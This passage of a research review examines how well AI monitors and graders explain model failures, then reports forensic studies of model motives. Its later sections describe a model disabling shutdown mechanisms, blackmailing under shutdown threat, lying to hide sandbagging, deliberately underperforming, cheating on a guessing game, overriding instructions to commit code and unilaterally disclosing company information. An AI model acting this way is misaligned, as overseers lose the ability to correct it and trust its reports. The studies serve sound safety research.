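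The rationale is partly right, since the model did discuss the metadata and the conflict did confuse it, but it gets the role of the metadata backwards. The monitor's instructions listed reliance on metadata hints as a warning sign, and the monitor may have reacted to the mention without following what the model did next. In another case, a monitor faulted a model for not following the cue, objecting that the model's answer, D, conflicted with planted code that gave the answer as C.

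Yang and colleagues estimate that false alarms, in which the monitor flagged a model that had resisted a cue, made up 30.6% to 58.7% of responses, depending on the model. Missed cases, in which the monitor didn't flag a model that had followed the cue, made up 1.2% to 3.6%. The low miss rate doesn't show much skill, because the monitor flagged so many responses that it could hardly miss many.

The false-alarm figures are also rougher than they look. Yang and colleagues multiplied the share of responses that the monitor flagged by the share in which the model kept its answer, which assumes that the two are independent. Suppose that 80 of 100 responses resist the cue and the monitor flags 60. The formula gives a false-alarm rate of 48%, but if the monitor caught all 20 responses that followed the cue, its other 40 flags would be false alarms, a rate of 40%. No one counted how many flags came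 with a rationale that misdescribed the cue's role, so the percentages don't measure how often the monitor misread the reasoning.

The results also depend on which model serves as the monitor. Most come from Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite, a small, cheap model. GPT-4o-mini raised more false alarms, while GPT-5-nano raised few but missed more misbehaviour.

### Detecting a behaviour without explaining it

Many developers care more about catching a model's misbehaviour than about knowing why it happened. For them, the relevant property is monitorability, which means that a reader can predict something about the behaviour from the model's reasoning or output. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, make this precise by requiring a monitor to beat a simple baseline on cases it hasn't seen before. Monitorability therefore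 depends on the monitor as well as on the reasoning.

In one test, a jury of three OpenAI models graded analyses of possible security flaws in code. It was given the code, the graded model's reasoning and final answer, and a reference answer, and it labelled each analysis "correct", "partially correct" or "incorrect". On 59 analyses by DeepSeek-14B, the jury's accuracy was 0.42. Labelling every analysis "correct" would have given an accuracy of 0.53.

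In one case, DeepSeek-14B claimed that null characters inside a string would make a program reserve too little memory for two copies of it. The jury unanimously accepted this claim, but it was false. The functions that measure and copy the string all stop at the first null character, so the copies fit. The jury had enough information to see this without knowing whether DeepSeek's reasoning was faithful. By contrast, two people given the same material agreed with each other moderately well.

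By design, the test set included many cases that an earlier monitor had got wrong, and three labels are harder to match than two. When Li and colleagues asked only whether each analysis was fully correct, the jury scored 0.66, against the same baseline of 0.53, though the difference wasn't statistically significant. A jury of models from three companies scored 0.71. Li and colleagues expect newer models, such as GPT-6 and Claude Opus 5.5, to judge better.

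A monitor may predict a behaviour perfectly without identifying its cause, because it can rely on any sign that accompanies the behaviour. Macar and colleagues found such a sign in a model that screened job applications. When the model wrote "Therefore, the answer is no", it rejected the applicant 99% of the time, so a monitor could predict the decision from that sentence. But resampling showed that the sentence had very little effect on the decision, because the earlier reasoning had already determined it.

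Li and colleagues' other experiment has the same gap. They told DeepSeek-14B that a Stanford professor favoured a particular answer, which was wrong, and asked GPT-5.4 to identify the cases in which this had changed the model's answer. GPT-5.4 was right in all 22 cases, but so was a rule that checked only whether the final answer matched the professor's, without using the reasoning. That rule would also flag a model that chose the professor's answer because it had misread the question. The evidence that the professor's opinion mattered came from a comparison GPT-5.4 hadn't made. DeepSeek-14B answered the same questions correctly when the researchers left the opinion out.

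## Can a grader find what made an agent fail, and does a successful repair prove it?

DeepSeek-14B answered a single question, so the researchers could test the influence of the professor's opinion by asking again without it. A failed agent is harder to examine because its log may run to more than a hundred steps, often with several language models passing work to one another. To find the fault so they can fix it, developers ask a grader to read the log and name the agent and the step responsible, a task called failure attribution.

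### The decisive error

Most work on failure attribution looks for the decisive error, which is the earliest step that, if corrected, would have led to success:

$$t^* = \min\{\,t : \text{the run succeeds once a correct action replaces step } t\,\}.$$

This definition is counterfactual because it concerns a run that never took place, in which the agent acted differently at step $t$. To check whether a step meets the definition, someone would have to restore the situation just before that step, change the action and let the agents continue. A grader that only reads the log has to guess how the changed run would have ended.

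In *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) argue that a reader in this position can't distinguish what caused a failure from what merely accompanied it. They cite MAST, a catalogue of 14 types of agent failure, whose creators noticed that failures to verify work are also frequent in successful runs. So even if an agent didn't verify its result in a failed run, that may not be why the run failed.

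Their own analysis of ActBench, a collection of agent-safety tests, gives another example. The harmful content came through an outside service's response in 84.9% of the runs in which an attack succeeded, but 84.6% of the labelled tasks used that route, so the first figure doesn't show that the route is more dangerous than others. After adjustment for the type of attack and behaviour, the odds ratio was 1.15, with an interval from 0.63 to 2.02, which is compatible with no difference between the routes.

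The definition of a decisive error also doesn't specify what counts as a correct action. Replacing the first message in a run with one that contains the answer to the task would make almost any failed run succeed, so if that counted as a correction, step 1 would nearly always be the decisive error. Readers use common sense to rule out such corrections, but they don't all rule out the same ones.

### Scores on Who&When

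The standard test is Who&When, a 2025 benchmark of 184 logs of failed runs from 127 multi-agent systems. An algorithm generated some of the systems, and people designed the others. Several annotators read each log, named the agent and step responsible for the failure, gave a reason in plain language, and settled their disagreements by discussion.

The benchmark came with three ways of prompting a grader. In All-at-Once, the grader sees the whole log. In Step-by-Step, it sees one step at a time and judges after each whether the decisive error has occurred. In Binary Search, it judges which half of the log contains the error, then repeats the process on that half.

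The table gives the percentage of logs in which a grader named the same step or agent as the annotators. The short logs come from the generated systems and average about 9 steps, while the long ones average about 29.

| Grader | Step, short logs | Step, long logs | Agent, short logs | Agent, long logs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 19.1 | 4.2 | 29.1 | 12.0 |
| Original All-at-Once score | 12.5 | 5.3 | 54.3 | 55.2 |
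| GPT-4o with numbered steps | 40.5 | 20.7 | 58.7 | 52.3 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 50.8 | 35.7 | 66.7 | 82.1 |

On the short logs, the original grader found the step less often than random guessing would, partly for the trivial reason that the steps weren't numbered. When Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) reran the test with GPT-4o in *DoVer*, the model named a step number beyond the end of the log in 21% of the short logs and 14% of the long ones. Numbering the steps raised its accuracy on the short logs from 15% to 40%.

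The scores for Claude Opus 5 come from October 2026, when Zheng, Wu and colleagues tested twelve models for *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026). The percentages are consistent with test sets of 63 short and 28 long logs, so small differences between models mean little. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 39.3% on steps in the long logs, which would mean it got one more log right than Opus 5.

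It is much easier to identify the agent that caused a failure than the step. In 28 long logs, Opus 5 identified the right agent in 23 but the right step in only 10. An engineer using its answers would usually have known which agent to examine, but in more than half of those cases would have looked at the wrong step.

### Reading the grader's activations

Zheng and colleagues asked whether graders lack the ability to find the failing step or just fail to report it. They ran seven open-weight models of 0.5 to 7 billion parameters as graders and recorded their activations, the numbers that a network computes internally, at the end of each step in the log. They then trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that gives each step a score, on logs with known labels. With $\hat{x}_k$ for the standardised activations at step $k$, the probe's choice is

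$$\hat{e} = \arg\max_k \left(w^\top \hat{x}_k + b\right).$$

On the short logs, the probes matched the annotators' step in 37% to 48% of cases, depending on the model. The same models' written answers matched it in 11% to 24%, even with the best of three prompts for each model. On the long logs, the figures were 18% to 29% for the probes and 4% to 18% for the written answers. Zheng and colleagues call this difference a "knows-but-won't-say" gap.

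They also tried to close the gap with a method they call grafting. They looked for two kinds of attention heads (parts of the network that draw information from earlier text): "locator" heads, which concentrated on the failing step, and "writer" heads, which strongly influenced the written answer. They then fed the step favoured by the locator heads into the writer heads. This raised accuracy on the short logs to between 22% and 38%, and beat the best prompt for each model. The activations therefore contained information that the network could use when grafting routed it to the answer.

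"Knows" may still be too strong a word. The probes learned from labelled examples and the prompted models didn't, so a probe may have picked up the annotators' habits, such as a preference for early steps. Zheng and colleagues also didn't run probes on the large models. Opus 5's written answers were more accurate than the best probe on both sets of logs, and nobody has shown that Opus 5 has a similar gap.

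The more basic limit for explaining the agent's failure is that these activations belong to the grader, so probing them can't add evidence about the agent's own computation.

### Labels that experts dispute

Problems with the labels may explain some of the graders' low scores. Under Who&When's annotation guide, which Ma and colleagues reproduce, annotators pick the agent that made the most serious mistake, and then that agent's first mistake. If no agent made an obvious mistake, they are to "decide one single agent in your mind". These instructions are reasonable for getting one label per log, but the most serious mistake isn't necessarily the one whose correction would have made the run succeed, and no annotator could tell from the log whether it was.

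Ma and colleagues reviewed the 29 logs based on GAIA, a set of questions that require web searches and other tools, and judged the labels uncertain in 14. There were three reasons, and some logs had more than one:

- In 9 logs, the agents had made several attempts with different strategies, each with its own possible error.
- In 5, the fault lay between two agents. One supervisor told a browsing agent to click a control that didn't exist, and the browsing agent clicked something unrelated instead of reporting the problem.
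- In 7, Ma and colleagues found no clear error at the labelled step.

GPT-5 named the labelled step in 53% of the 15 cases with more certain labels and 7% of the uncertain ones. We would expect this gap if many of the uncertain labels were arbitrary, but the certain cases were probably also easier. In five of them, the labelled step was a call to the language model that a content filter had blocked. An explicit error message in the log gives a grader good grounds for naming a cause.

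*Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026) treats disagreement as part of the task. Three experts independently read 289 logs and marked every step they thought had contributed to the failure. Of the steps that anyone marked, all three experts marked 16.2%, two marked 27.8%, and only one marked 56.1%. The experts disagreed partly because they preferred different strategies. An expert who thinks the agents should have searched the web first will object to an early attempt to write code, while another will accept it.

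In and colleagues then sampled each grader three times and compared its ranking of the steps with the experts'. A perfect ranking would score 1. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.44 on the long logs and 0.79 on the short ones, while random rankings scored 0.13 and 0.31. GPT-5.1, acting as a judge, also found that Claude's reasons agreed well with the experts'. In and colleagues conclude that earlier benchmarks had made graders look worse than they are.

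That is fair if the aim is to match expert readers. But nobody reran the agents, so a high score shows that graders and experts interpret logs in similar ways. Nisbett and Wilson's observers also agreed closely with the readers of the job application, including on ratings where both groups were wrong about the causes. The "hypothesis verification" in *VerifyMAS* (Qiao, Tong and colleagues, 2026) has the same limit, because a grader checks whether the log supports, contradicts or leaves open each possible error on a list, and no agent runs again.

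### DoVer: edit the log and run it again

Ma and colleagues built DoVer, short for "do-then-verify", to put such hypotheses to a test. It works in four stages:

1. A language model splits the log into trials, each consisting of a plan and the steps that carried it out.
2. For each trial, a grader proposes a hypothesis that names the faulty step and agent and gives a reason.
3. A model turns the hypothesis into an edit, either to the plan or to an instruction from the supervising agent.
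4. The system returns to a saved checkpoint at that step, inserts the edit and continues from there, three times.

DoVer counts the hypothesis as validated if at least two of the three runs succeed. If fewer succeed, it checks whether the agents carried out the edited instruction in at least two runs. If they did, the hypothesis is partially validated if they also got at least one milestone further in those runs, and refuted if they didn't. All other cases are inconclusive. Language models judge both the progress and whether the agents followed the edit.

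One validated case involved a question about a Chicago building that required finding an entry in NASA's picture archive. The browsing agent had scrolled through the archive aimlessly. DoVer replaced the scrolling with a search limited to the right week in August 2015, and the agents went on to find the architect. In a refuted case, the grader claimed that the browsing agent couldn't find a data file. The log alone was enough to reject this diagnosis, because it showed that the agent had already opened the file. When DoVer told the agent to open it, the agent did so again and the run still failed.

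The table shows the percentage of edited runs that succeeded, then the outcomes for the hypotheses. The agents and DoVer both used GPT-4o.

| Failed tasks | Runs that succeeded | Validated | Partially validated | Refuted | Inconclusive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AssistantBench, from Who&When | 17.6 | 15.3 | 4.2 | 13.9 | 66.7 |
| GAIA, from Who&When | 17.6 | 16.2 | 5.1 | 21.2 | 57.6 |
| Other GAIA tasks, easiest level | 27.5 | 34.9 | 12.7 | 23.8 | 28.6 |

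In Ma and colleagues' summary of these results, the edits turned 18% to 28% of failed trials into successes and validated or refuted 30% to 60% of hypotheses. Each task had about three trials on average, so the success rates are shares of failed trials, not of failed tasks. On a separate set of mathematics problems, with a different agent system, 49% of the edited runs succeeded.

The inconclusive cases could also help find gaps in the agents' tools. In one, DoVer told the browsing agent to jump to the bottom of an article, but the agent had no tool for that and scrolled down one page. After Ma and colleagues added a scrolling tool and improved the handling of PDF files, DoVer could repair this case and two others. In the Who&When log for the same article, the annotators had blamed step 4, where Ma and colleagues saw no obvious error. The logged run had ended when a content filter blocked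 a call at step 24.

The most important finding for failure attribution is that several edits could each repair the same failed task. Suppose that corrections at steps 12, 40 and 70 would each have led to success. By convention, the definition selects step 12 as the decisive error because it is the earliest, but an engineer may prefer to fix the problem at step 40. A run may also have no decisive error. If it contains two mistakes and either one is enough to ruin the result, correcting only one won't save it. DoVer would then tend to refute a hypothesis that had identified a real mistake.

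### An edit that works may miss the cause

Gemma would almost certainly have given the right range for randomNum(10, 2) if the prompt had included the sentence "This function returns values from 2 to 11." That sentence would have fixed the answer whatever had caused the error, so its success wouldn't be evidence that the parameter names were to blame, or that Gemma couldn't do the arithmetic. To identify the cause, we need to know whether the failure depended on the specific factor named in the diagnosis.

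DoVer's edits can similarly go beyond their diagnoses. The model that writes them is supposed to make the smallest fix that will work, but it receives the correct answer to the task, so it can steer the agents toward a result they had no way of knowing. In the NASA example, the new search instruction was also good advice in general, and it would probably have helped an agent that had scrolled aimlessly, misread the date, or never understood the question.

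*CausalFlow* (2026) makes the same substitution explicit in its scoring. For each step of a failed run, a language model proposes $K$ corrected versions, and the step gets a "causal responsibility score" of 1 if at least one of them turns the failure into a success. This tests whether some correction is sufficient. More steps will pass as the model tries more corrections, although the original failure is the same. Where the system can't execute the remaining steps, *CausalFlow* predicts their outcome, which reintroduces the guesswork that a rerun was supposed to remove.

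A successful repair is still some evidence for a diagnosis, but the evidence is weaker the more often the repair would work even if the diagnosis were wrong. As an invented example, suppose a diagnosis has a 50% chance of being right, and its repair succeeds 60% of the time if it is right and 40% if it is wrong, because the repair contains useful advice either way. A success then raises the probability of the diagnosis only from 50% to 60%. If the repair would succeed 10% of the time with a wrong diagnosis, a success raises that probability to about 86%.

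### What a rerun needs for comparison

The simplest way to estimate how often an agent would succeed without a repair is to continue from the same checkpoint with no edit. Agents behave differently from run to run, and some failures are bad luck. If an unedited run had a 30% chance of success, an edit with no effect would still be followed by success in at least two of three runs about 22% of the time, and DoVer would validate the hypothesis behind it. DoVer compares its edited runs with the original failure, which doesn't rule this out.

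Ma and colleagues also tested two baselines that criticise the final answer and then either revise it or let the agents continue for another round. Neither rescued any of the 26 failed GAIA tasks from Who&When, so intervening in the middle of a run probably helps. But neither baseline restarted the run from the point of intervention, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of the diagnosis from the effect of a second attempt from that point.

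A second useful control is an edit that shouldn't work, such as a neutral message of the same length or a correction at the wrong step. According to Pakhomov and Nijkamp, *REFLECT* includes both. It tests each diagnosis with a matching patch and uses the result to revise the diagnosis. In its basic test, *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) resamples a step of the run and compares the outcomes, so it needs no written correction. For steps that matter only in combination, it uses Shapley values, which average a step's contribution over different combinations of the others. Its validation so far relies on artificial examples with known causes.

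A run restored from a checkpoint can differ from the original even if nothing has been edited. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved 24 states of a test environment in which tools failed at random, then continued from each state with a fixed program instead of a language model. Copies restored from the same state always agreed with one another, but they differed from the original run in 9 of 24 states when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 of 24 at a 20% failure rate. The saved state had left out the position in the sequence of random numbers that determined when tools failed, and including it removed all the differences. None of the differences had changed the final grade, so checking outcomes alone would not have revealed the problem. The experiment doesn't show how much the problem would affect a real agent, but an edited run should be compared with unedited runs from the same restored state,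 as well as with the original log.

An edited log can also contradict the agent's actual environment. If an agent deleted a file at step 5, an experimenter can remove the deletion from the log, but the file will still be missing when the agent continues. ChainSWE, a benchmark that Pakhomov and Nijkamp describe, changes the environment instead. Coding agents fixed 58.9% of bugs when each new task began with a correct repository, and 36.5% when it began with the code left by earlier tasks. The two conditions differ in the code the agent inherits, so the comparison directly tests whether that code causes failures, but it gives an average effect and doesn't explain any single failure.

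Researchers can also know the cause of a failure by planting it. *Who&When Pro* replays the opening of a successful run exactly, injects an error and lets the run continue to failure. This produced 12,326 failures with known starting points. *AgenTracer* also creates labels by replay and fault injection, and uses them to train an 8-billion-parameter grader that beat much larger models on Who&When. However, planted errors may be easier to recognise than natural ones. *LongRCA Bench* uses 1,140 long, natural failures, but its labels again depend on someone's diagnosis.

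A grader can also gather new evidence. In *Verifying the Verifiers*, graders could execute code, run tests and examine errors in a sandbox, partly to separate an agent's mistakes from defects in the task. The best grader agreed with human annotators almost as well as the annotators agreed with one another (a kappa of about 0.83, compared with 0.93, where 1 is perfect agreement). If a grader runs a test and finds that the test rejects correct code, the grader has direct evidence that the task was defective.

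### Feedback can help without a correct diagnosis

Many developers have a practical reason to trust rationales. Systems often improve when a language model reads comments on their failures and rewrites their prompts, which may suggest that the comments identify causes.

The best-known example is GEPA, a method for reflective prompt optimization, which means improving a prompt by having a language model reflect on what happened when the system used it. Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *GEPA*, repeat the following steps:

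1. Choose a prompt from a pool of candidates and run the system on a small batch of tasks.
2. Collect the logs, the scores and any written feedback, such as compiler errors or rubric items that the output failed.
3. Have a language model attribute the successes and failures to parts of the prompt and write a new version.
4. Run the new prompt on the same batch, and add it to the pool only if the score improves.

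GEPA also favours prompts that do best on at least one task, so that the search doesn't get stuck on a single approach. Across six tasks, it beat GRPO, a common reinforcement-learning method, by 6% on average and by up to 20%, while using up to 35 times fewer runs. It beat MIPROv2, the leading prompt optimizer at the time, by more than 10%.

In the fourth step, GEPA keeps a rewrite if it raises the score, whether or not the diagnosis behind it was right. If each rewrite had a one-in-ten chance of improving the score, regardless of the diagnosis, there would still be an 88% chance of at least one improvement in 20 attempts. GEPA's efficiency makes it unlikely that its feedback is that uninformative, but feedback can be informative without explaining the failure. For example, a prompt writer can learn what a correct answer looks like from "The range should be 2 to 11." One of GEPA's prompts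 began as a single line asking for a search query. The optimized version explained, with examples, that the query should find documents the first search had missed. Those instructions could help regardless of what caused the earlier failures.

*STEVE* (2026) found that one round of feedback on failed cases improved a prompt considerably, but further rounds on hard cases eventually made the prompts worse. Feedback on correct cases sharply lowered accuracy, as if it were a random disturbance. So the content of the feedback matters, but a failed case supplies information about what the prompt gets wrong even if the accompanying explanation is mistaken.

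*What Should the Reflector See?* (2026) compared different kinds of evidence to show a prompt optimizer. Showing it only failures raised accuracy on a set of mathematics problems from 34.0% to 67.7%, but lowered it by 3.1 points on GPQA, the science benchmark. On a test of instruction following, the best strategy, "No-examples+Val", scored 36.5% against a baseline of 30.0%. The paper suggests that feedback on failures improves reusable methods of reasoning, but acknowledges that its results don't establish this mechanism. Small gains can also appear when the prompt hasn't changed. A strategy with an LLM judge had the highest average on GPQA, 66.4% against a baseline of 65.3%, although it had kept the original prompt.

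Some researchers call this kind of written feedback a "textual gradient", by analogy with the calculations used to adjust a network's weights in training. *Textual Gradients are a Flawed Metaphor for Automatic Prompt Optimization* (2025) rejects the analogy in its title. It describes a procedure with three prompts: one to get guidance on improving the outputs, one to turn that guidance into suggestions for the system's prompt, and one to apply them. The procedure doesn't require an explanation of why the system produced the original output, and none of the prompts is used to get one.

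Wrong diagnoses can do harm when nothing filters them out. *Honest Lying* (2026) studied agents that write reflections on their failures and reuse them in later attempts. Some agents got stuck because they kept relying on an incorrect reflection. This happened in 17% of cases with feedback from unit tests, and in 32% to 82% when the agents learned only whether they had passed or failed. Requiring the agent to quote the failed step before naming a root cause helped on one type of task, but only enough to match an agent with no memory of its failures. It worked better to have a program extract the failed steps from the log, so that the agent didn't have to diagnose itself.

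An experimenter can test whether feedback helps because it is correct by replacing it with feedback that is wrong for the case. *Repair, Retry, and the Cost of Hindsight* (2026) describes such a design for formal theorem proving, where a program checks each proof and returns an error message. The researchers replace the true message with one from another problem and leave the rest of the prompt unchanged. In some conditions, they match the false message to the true one by length and broad type of error, so that any remaining advantage of the true message has to come from its details. For one model, the matched message was identical to the true one on 37 of 137 problems, so the swap changed nothing on those problems. A grader's comment that an agent "did not verify its result" may likewise fit another failed run just as well.

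## When a behaviour is put down to a motive, what do closer tests find?

Readers can check the comment that an agent "did not verify its result" against the log. Labels such as "deceptive" or "self-preserving" also imply a motive. These labels may come from a grader, the researchers who built the test, or people commenting on it afterwards. Researchers have re-examined several such cases with experiments, and the motive that seemed obvious was often wrong or only part of the explanation.

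### Two readings of a whistleblower

In *Human-like moral judgments conceal divergent motive attributions in large language models*, Wu and Dreher (2026) gave five language models a story that people had judged in an earlier study. A physician either stays silent about fraudulent billing or reports it to the hospital, a regulator or a newspaper. On scales from 1 to 6, the models and the people rated the physician's moral character and how far each of four motives applied: duty, a wish to help others, self-interest, and a wish to harm a colleague.

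The models' average character ratings for the four versions of the story correlated at 0.90 to 0.95 with those of 125 people. A correlation across only four averages is weak evidence of agreement. Llama-3.1-8B reached 0.92 even though it rated silence and going to the newspaper almost identically. The models' motive ratings matched people's less well. The table shows how much each rating changed when the physician reported the fraud instead of staying silent.

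| Rating | People | Range across the five models |
|---|---|---|
| Moral character | +1.23 | +0.62 to +2.61 |
| Duty | +2.55 | +0.62 to +4.95 |
| Wish to help others | −0.01 | +0.65 to +3.52 |
| Self-interest | −0.80 | −3.07 to −0.31 |
| Wish to harm a colleague | +0.66 | −0.38 to +0.49 |

People thought better of a physician who spoke up, but they suspected more hostility and didn't see a stronger wish to help others. All five models rated the wish to help as stronger. People who suspected hostility also thought less of the physician, but in four of the models the two ratings were less closely related.

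The physician is fictional, so there was no real motive for the people or the models to identify. The models are also fairly old, and they gave the top rating so often that some of the comparisons are unreliable. But the study is a good reason not to treat a grader's agreement with human verdicts as evidence that it names the right motives. If one of these models graded an agent that had reported wrongdoing, its rationale might call the agent altruistic because the model tends to attribute altruism to whistleblowers.

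### How model forensics works

Model forensics is the investigation of why a model did something worrying, after someone has caught it. Aditya Singh, Gerson Kroiz and colleagues (2026) practised it on behaviours with several plausible motives, in environments they had built for the purpose. Their method has three parts:

1. Read many runs, including the chains of thought, and list the motives that could explain the behaviour.
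2. Change the prompt or the environment so that rival motives predict different behaviour, then run the model again.
3. Check whether other methods with different weaknesses, such as resampling the reasoning or questioning the model, give the same answer.

This works even if the chain of thought is unfaithful, because it is used to suggest hypotheses. The third part is needed because nobody has the true answer to compare with. For that reason, the paper *Model Incrimination*, which applies the approach to six environments, uses agreement between independent experiments as its standard of evidence.

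### Why did Kimi K2.5 warn the investors?

One of the environments is a machine version of the physician's dilemma. Singh and colleagues told Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, to make a company's funding email to investors as compelling as possible. The company's files included a legal review showing that its main client, a government agency in Myanmar, used the product to track the Rohingya, a persecuted minority. In 65% of runs, as judged by the grader Gemini 3 Pro, Kimi blew the whistle by adding these concerns to the email. It never did this when the review contained nothing troubling.

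The researchers listed possible motives from Kimi's chains of thought, including ethical objections, legal duty and a wish to protect the investors or the company. They also listed a sentence in the prompt about an automated workflow whose logs people rarely checked, because it might make Kimi act on a concern it already had. They then changed one thing at a time.

| Change to the environment | Whistleblowing rate |
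|---|---|
| None | 65% |
| The product tracks vehicles instead of people | 35% |
| No sentence about the automated workflow | 51% |
| The review states that investors face no risk | 54% |
| The review states that the operations are legal | 56% |
| Kimi learns that disclosure would probably sink the company | 57% |
| The company is in Sweden instead of Myanmar | 59% |

Of these edits, removing the ethical content reduced the whistleblowing rate the most, but more than half of the whistleblowing remained, so ethics can't be the whole explanation. The rate fell to about 3% only when the researchers also removed the legal concerns, a remark that the company had misdescribed its client to investors, and the setting in Myanmar.

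Changing one detail at a time can lead an investigator to rule out a real cause, such as the country where the company is based. With everything else in place, moving the company to Sweden lowered the rate by 6 points, which is within the margin of error. With the ethical content, the legal concerns and the remark about misdescription removed, the same move lowered it from 19% to 3%. If Kimi has several reasons to speak up and any one of them is often enough, removing one changes little.

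In another test, Singh and colleagues changed only the recipient. Kimi disclosed the surveillance in 88% of emails to the company's board, 65% to investors and 56% to a possible buyer, but in only 29% to a reporter, 23% to a regulator and 11% to landlords. If Kimi had just objected to the surveillance, it should have been at least as likely to tell a reporter. Singh and colleagues conclude that Kimi was protecting recipients who stood to lose money.

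That is plausible, although a warning about a client also fits more naturally into a funding pitch than into a letter to a landlord. The result also makes it less clear that ethical concern was the largest single cause, since replacing investors with landlords lowered the rate by 54 points, while removing the ethical content lowered it by 30. The size of a drop depends on both how drastic the edit was and how much the factor mattered, so it ranks motives only roughly.

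Kimi's own statements would have suggested a different order. When Kimi had to justify each change to the email in an audit note, Gemini found investor protection and legal compliance in nearly all the notes and ethical concerns in 84%, so a grader that counted mentions would have put ethics third. Perhaps an audit note invites the kind of reason that an auditor would accept. When the researchers asked Kimi to rank its motives instead, it put human rights first most often, which fits the experiments better. In 70 runs where Kimi had warned the investors, the researchers also asked whether it wanted to protect the investors or use them to hold the company to account. It chose protection every time. Each answer is reasonable on its own, and without the experiments there would have been little reason to prefer one over another.

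Some of the results are still unexplained. In a variant where the product helped a government to move people off their land, a bare statement that everything was legal lowered whistleblowing from 62% to 33%. Citing specific laws lowered it only to 46%, though this should be more convincing. Kimi may also have suspected that it was being tested. It wrote this in fewer than 10% of runs, but a model can suspect a test without writing it down. The researchers excluded the runs with written suspicion after finding that Kimi behaved much the same in them.

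### A cover-up for consistency's sake

In another environment, Singh and colleagues applied the label "deceptive" themselves. DeepSeek-R1 took an easy mathematics test and found a note from a previous instance of itself, in which that instance explained that it had made the questions too easy on purpose so that nobody could properly assess the models for use in autonomous weapons. R1 was then asked whether it had noticed anything suspicious. It answered "no" 46.9% of the time, which the researchers counted as deception.

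R1's deception seems to have depended partly on who did the tampering, though a grader would probably put it down to an objection to weapons, which is the natural explanation. When a whistleblowing employee had done the tampering for the same reason, R1's deception rate fell to 7.4%, while other models' rates fell by half at most. In its chains of thought, R1 had often argued that it was the same model as the note's author and so should act consistently with it, which suggests why its rate fell. When the researchers resampled the reasoning to exclude sentences about the author's identity, the deception rate fell from 46.9% to 33.0%.

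The weapons mattered as well, since R1 concealed the tampering in only 1 of 86 runs when the previous instance had done it just for fun. The concealment rate also dropped considerably when the researchers deleted the note's last line, "I hope you understand why I did this." So "R1 wants to be consistent with itself" is a better description than "R1 opposes weapons", but R1 needed a good reason and some encouragement to act that way.

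Singh and colleagues considered whether R1 might just find a note from itself more believable. They dismissed this explanation because R1's reasoning expressed doubt about the note at similar rates in both versions, 12.2% when the note came from a previous instance and 16.6% when it came from an employee. This evidence is weaker than that from changing the note's author, because the rates count only doubts that R1 wrote down.

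### Shortcuts that really do save effort

Closer tests don't always find a more innocent motive than the one suspected. *Model Incrimination* reports that Kimi K2 Thinking, a related model, takes shortcuts because of a genuine disposition towards less effort. In one task, Kimi had to add an automatic check to a code library and then commit the change. The library already contained many errors that the check looks for, and these blocked the commit. In 13% of runs, Kimi went against its instructions and committed the change without fixing the errors. It often said in its chain of thought that fixing them would be a lot of work.

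The researchers turned that remark into predictions. If Kimi was avoiding work, it should take the shortcut less often when there were fewer errors to fix, and the rate fell steadily as predicted. If it had misunderstood the task and thought it should leave the errors alone, it should sometimes recommend leaving them when asked about the situation as an outsider, but it never did. "Lazy" is therefore a fair label here, as long as it means only that the amount of work affects the choice.

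It is harder to establish whether Kimi knew the user would object. The researchers let it choose how much of its work a reviewer would see. A model that wanted to hide a shortcut should have chosen a narrow review more often after taking one, and Kimi didn't. But it may have suspected a test, failed to see that it could hide the shortcut, or been willing to take shortcuts but not to hide them. The paper leaves the question open.

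Asking the model doesn't settle this kind of question either. In a guessing game that Singh and colleagues designed, Kimi K2 Thinking had to find a secret number from hints that were wrong 30% of the time, and it could cheat by reading the file that held the answer. It cheated in 76.8% of runs, compared with 8.1% when the hints were always right. When asked straight after cheating whether reading the file was legitimate, it answered yes about 80% of the time, but it never did so when asked about the same behaviour as an outsider. A copy of Kimi working as a grader would therefore condemn cheating that the Kimi in the game would usually defend. Neither opinion is good evidence of how Kimi interpreted the rules when it opened the file.

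### Shutdown and blackmail

Self-preservation is probably the most alarming motive that people attribute to models, and two well-known experiments seemed to show it. In the first, Schlatter and colleagues gave models mathematics problems and set up a mechanism to shut the models down. Some models disabled the mechanism, even when the prompt told them to allow the shutdown. The researchers presented this as a study of self-preservation.

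Rajamanoharan and Nanda reanalysed the case in 2025. The models had two conflicting instructions, to finish the problems and to allow the shutdown, and it seemed unclear which took priority. When the prompt made clear that the shutdown instruction took priority, the behaviour disappeared. *Position* (Gupta, Nutter and colleagues, 2026) uses the case as an example of research that lacked a control for a simpler explanation.

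The reanalysis shows that the behaviour can be explained without self-preservation. It doesn't fully rule out that motive, because a model that preferred to keep running but obeyed clear orders would also have stopped. To distinguish these possibilities, a researcher could keep the instructions fixed and vary whether disabling the mechanism would keep the model running.

The other experiment is the blackmail scenario described earlier, in which a model faces shutdown. The original prompt told the model to consider what its situation implied for its ability to keep pursuing its goals. Hopman and colleagues removed this instruction, and Claude Opus 4.1's blackmail rate fell from 86% to 18%. (Sentences about survival in the chain of thought also made little difference, as Macar and colleagues found with other models.)

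So the prompt strongly influenced the blackmail. But an instruction to think about its goals might suggest to the model that the scenario calls for drastic action, or it might draw out a concern for survival that the model already had. The remaining 18% also needs an explanation. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, an introduction from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes such findings as easy to misread because researchers deliberately set up the conflicts and threats. The rates are also out of date. A July 2026 follow-up reports that Anthropic has since made substantial progress on the original blackmail tests.

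### Was o3 confused?

Researchers still disagree about why OpenAI's reasoning model o3 gave wrong answers on purpose. *Frontier Models Are Capable of In-Context Scheming* introduced the test, in which a model has to answer arithmetic questions and finds a document saying that developers won't deploy any model that scores above 50%, and will train it to forget arithmetic instead. In Singh and colleagues' version, R1 deliberately underperformed in 60.5% of runs and o3 in 31.6%.

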